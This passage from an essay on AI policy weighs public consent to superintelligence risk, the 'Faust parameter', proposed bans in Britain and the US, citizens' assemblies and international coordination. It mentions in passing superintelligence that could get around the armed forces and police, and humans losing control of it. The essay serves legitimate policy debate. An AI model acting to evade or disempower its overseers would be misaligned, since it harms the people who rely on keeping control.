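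The laboratories' reply that nobody voted on the printing press also applies here. Häggström could answer that the inventor of the press did not know what it would do, whereas AI companies announce in advance the transformation they expect, so the public can be asked about something definite. That is a fair answer, but it makes the duty to ask depend on how well a company can predict the effects of its technology.

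Häggström says such collective consent would require a country to hold elections in which AI risk was central to the campaign and voters were well informed about it. But he treats this consent as necessary for the companies, not sufficient. He also argues that it is impermissible to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone, and a vote can't provide those guarantees.

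### The Faust parameter

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the term "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil, for the largest chance of human extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. He puts his own at 2%. Häggström reports Aaronson's reason, which is that advanced AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten to wipe it out.

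Häggström won't say exactly how much risk he would accept. He thinks it would be absurd to worry about a chance of 1 in 10³⁰, which is smaller than the chance of setting off a global catastrophe by crossing a street. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. He takes that number seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can lead to strange conclusions. He puts the current risk well above 10%, far more than he would accept. Others dispute that estimate, but he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before releasing a model.

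He also warns against applying the parameter to one model at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new model from OpenAI's competitors. If the risks are independent, extinction becomes more likely than not by the 35th release. Keeping the total risk from 35 models to 2% would require a limit of about 0.06% each. The risks may not be independent, since several models could share a flaw, and the total would then grow more slowly. But later models will be more capable, so there is little reason to expect the risk per model to stay the same.

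The larger difficulty is that people will have different Faust parameters but must all face the same risk. Faust gambled only his own soul, while Aaronson's 2% is a chance that everyone dies, or 160 million expected deaths. A parliament could survey its citizens and set the legal limit at the median answer. That is a sensible way to choose a single number, but up to half of the citizens would then face a greater danger than they were willing to accept.

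### What the proposals would do

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories came from across American politics. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, mentions Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

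A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft international agreement. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. Members would check on one another by tracking AI chips and their use, and would ban research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify.

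Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded, drafted it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can neutralise or get around the authorities. ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists these authorities as the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

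Under ControlAI's draft, anyone who deliberately or recklessly develops such a system commits a crime. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and a company can be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Someone who develops one deliberately cannot plead that they hoped to produce benefits or followed a voluntary safety code. The draft also covers "precursors" by banning the automation of AI research, requiring large suppliers of computing power to keep records of their customers, and requiring developers to take precautions against improving certain AI skills, including hacking and manipulating people. Its prohibitions bind the government too, whereas the American state laws do not cover lawful federal activity.

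In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms people across most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Either criterion is enough, so the bill would ban even a superintelligence that was demonstrably harmless. The government could dissolve a company that broke the ban, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

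The American bill also pauses work on less capable systems. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, the same as the European threshold. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. This part of the bill is closer to reactor licensing than anything in the current state laws.

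The political scientist Hélène Landemore would rather give the decision to ordinary people. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators see inside their systems. But the laboratories would engage these evaluators and set the thresholds, so a rival company or a foreign government would have little reason to trust the results.

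### Polls and the November elections

Häggström cites polls suggesting that a "silent majority", at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. More recently, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered American voters in late September 2026, describing superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

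If the sample was random, the 58% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it is fairly good evidence that most American voters disliked the idea. But the question was about *companies*, and someone who distrusts them might accept a government project. Some people who oppose building superintelligence now might also want it in ten years. The term also became more confusing that month. President Trump had just told the United Nations that his administration would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. If a pollster doesn't define the term, some respondents may now think the question is about chatbots.

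A poll would not authorise the risk even if its wording were perfect. Respondents have usually not heard the two sides debate, and nobody has told them that their answers will decide the matter. They have not agreed to be bound by the result, and the pollster has not asked millions of other people. For the same reasons, the 58% who said "no" did not authorise anyone to imprison an AI developer. Polls are still useful evidence against a company's claim that the public has tacitly accepted what it is doing.

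The elections of 3 November 2026 were a better opportunity for the kind of consent Häggström describes. Sanders and Casar had said their bill should be a priority if the Democrats won Congress, and the Democrats won both chambers. But there is little sign that superintelligence decided the results. The votes most clearly connected with AI were on about 45 local measures concerning data centres. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, says that about 33 restrictive measures passed, mainly because of electricity bills, noise and the strain on infrastructure. Votes cast for those reasons don't show what people think about the risk of human extinction.

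The day after the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, called for putting a pause and a ban at the top of the Democrats' agenda. The new members have the authority to pass such a law, because voters elect a legislature to decide even matters that did not come up in the campaign. But they can't claim that the country voted for it. They would also have to reintroduce the bills, since unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January. Trump could then veto any bill they passed.

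### If an informed majority said yes

Suppose Häggström's conditions were met and well-informed voters, after a campaign solely about superintelligence, chose to build it despite a 1% risk of extinction. The proposals differ in how much effect that vote would have.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What would let superintelligence go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | An open letter with no legal force | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support |
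| Draft international agreement | A researchers' draft that binds nobody | Development becoming possible without the catastrophic risks |
| Sobel's bill | Not law, and without government support | Repeal by Parliament |
| Sanders and Casar's bills | Not law; both went to committees | Repeal by Congress |
| Landemore's assembly | A proposal in an essay | The assembly would set the pace |

Under the statement, voters' approval would not be enough, because scientists would also have to agree that the work was safe. The two conditions address different objections. If scientists agreed and were right, the public would be accepting an enormous change in how people live, but nothing like the 1% risk in the Licence Act. A majority has a much better claim to decide on such a change than on a serious chance of killing everyone. The statement doesn't specify how much agreement counts as a consensus,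 or which public has to support the project. If the American public's support is enough, the roughly 95% of people who live elsewhere are in the same position as the foreigners under the Licence Act.

The draft agreement gives voters no direct part in ending the restrictions, which depends on whether development has become safe. This protects people from a reckless majority, but somebody would have to judge when it was safe. If the coalition's governments did so, the United States and China would have the most influence, and countries outside the coalition would have to accept the decision.

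Sobel's bill and the Sanders and Casar legislation would be ordinary statutes, so a later majority could repeal them. This is useful because people who turn out to be wrong about the danger can change the law. But a majority could also quickly replace a ban with something like the Licence Act. Repeal would remove the threat of prison, and citizens who lost the vote might have some reason to respect the decision. But repeal would not waive anyone's claim against being endangered, especially the claims of people abroad.

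An assembly like the one Landemore and Tang propose would better represent people abroad. If its organisers drew 1,000 members by lot from the whole world, a country with 5% of the world's population, like the one in the Licence Act, would have about 50 of them. Suppose the 1,000 members heard the evidence and voted 600 to 400 to accept a 1% risk. The vote would be good evidence that, if equally well informed, about 60% of people worldwide would accept the risk and the other 40%, about 3.2 billion people, would refuse it. The members could not consent for the people who would refuse, because nobody had given them the power to do so.

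Landemore and Tang have the more modest aim of slowing AI development. An assembly needs less authority to do that, because a mistaken delay is easier to correct than a mistaken licence. Its members could reasonably slow development even if they had no right to accept the risk on everyone's behalf.

### What a ban would cost, and whom it would coerce

Supporters of a ban must also justify it to the people who would lose by it, such as the sick man whose objection created the veto problem. Common Dreams reports that AI's supporters expect superintelligent systems to help cure diseases, address climate change and end scarcity. If they are right, even a short delay would lead to many avoidable deaths.

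Miotti answers that a ban on superintelligence would still allow AI work that is useful for science, defence and the economy. This is a good answer if most of the benefits come from systems well short of superintelligence, such as AI that reads hospital scans.

But both bills reach further than the answer suggests. Under the American pause, nobody could fine-tune a covered model, so a hospital that wanted to adapt one to its own patients might have to wait until the new department was ready. The president would appoint the head of that department and could prolong the pause by delaying the appointment. ControlAI's draft presumes that a developer's work created a substantial risk if it materially improved a precursor skill. An engineer who made a model better at finding security holes to help companies fix them might have to explain to a court why she had not been reckless.

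The draft has some safeguards. Before ministers prescribe precautions for developers, they must tell Parliament what dangers the rules address and why the rules go no further than necessary, and must review that explanation at least every six months. A defendant can also avoid conviction by showing that she did not intend to contribute to an offence and could not reasonably have known that she was doing so. These protections matter, but life imprisonment is a severe penalty when experts may not be able to tell in advance where the legal limit lies.

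The coercion itself is easier to defend. Executives in Britain or California live under the laws of the legislature that would ban their project, and they can campaign against the ban. If they lose, they may think the ban foolish, but they can't complain that the majority has put their lives at risk. The law already stops people from keeping dangerous materials at home, even if they mean well.

Both governments have rejected a ban, though for different reasons. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, but *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government called it the wrong approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) adds that ministers were considering narrower measures against threats to national security. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers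 Play Catch Up* gave 13 November as the date for the bill's second reading and described the bill as unlikely to get much further. On 19 November, the Welsh MP Ben Lake was due to lead what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber.

The Trump administration sees AI mainly as a competition with China. The Standard reports that an executive order rejects overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licences for new models. In his September speech to the United Nations, Trump said his government would "only encourage superintelligence", though he seems to have meant AI in general.

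The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for "pacing", which would slow development without banning any particular kind of system. Alexander Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, has warned that people could lose control of a superintelligence but believes the industry can build one that gives everyone more power over their lives. Pacing gives researchers more time to make AI safe without giving up its potential benefits. Miotti objects that pacing would still lead to superintelligence. His objection holds if nobody ever learns to control it, but if a few more years of research would solve the problem, pacing could greatly reduce the danger.

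### Leaving it to China

If one country bans superintelligence, another might build it instead. Suppose that an American company would run a 10% risk of killing everyone, and that a Chinese rival, which will build superintelligence only if the Americans don't, would run a 15% risk. An American ban would then reduce the overall risk only if the chance that the rival goes ahead is less than two in three. If the risks were 1% and 5% instead, that chance would have to be less than one in five.

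The argument about China therefore depends less on how fast Chinese companies are than on how much safer the American ones would be. Someone who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence will consider an American system nearly as dangerous as a Chinese one, and will see little point in building it first. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are probably no keener than American ones to destroy the world.

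All of the sponsors want a ban to reach beyond their own country. Sobel's bill would commit Britain to seeking an international prohibition, and Sanders and Casar would have the United States pursue agreements abroad and use export controls. Miotti wants a group of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and deter everyone else, using the West's control over the chip supply to check that others comply. His plan could prevent a good deal of dangerous work, but some countries would be enforcing a rule on others that had never agreed to it. The enforcing countries could defend this as protecting their own people from a danger that crosses borders, which is a better justification than any vote in their own parliaments.

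Landemore and Tang think less force may be necessary, because they see the race as a "stag hunt". In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each would rather do this than catch a hare alone, but he will settle for the hare if he expects the others to leave. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two countries, racing is worth 4 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each country should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other will too. Reliable inspections could raise their confidence above that level without either country having to force the other.

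This works only if both countries would rather slow down together than win. If a government valued racing alone at 12, it would race whatever the other did, even with inspections. The laboratories' staff seem closer to stag-hunt preferences than Trump is, since Landemore and Tang report that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to support an international slowdown.

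Prime Minister Andy Burnham is seeking an international agreement without a ban. On 30 November 2026, he told a committee of MPs that the AI Security Institute, the British government's research body, thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wants its members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* sets out four guardrails, including checks by independent experts and the ability to step in when a system goes wrong.

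The guardrails do not include a public vote or an explicit prohibition. But Burnham's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems, which seems to forbid building a superintelligence if nobody can show that they could control it. The bans' sponsors would put the burden of proof on developers now and write it into criminal law, while Burnham has not yet said who would have to prove what.
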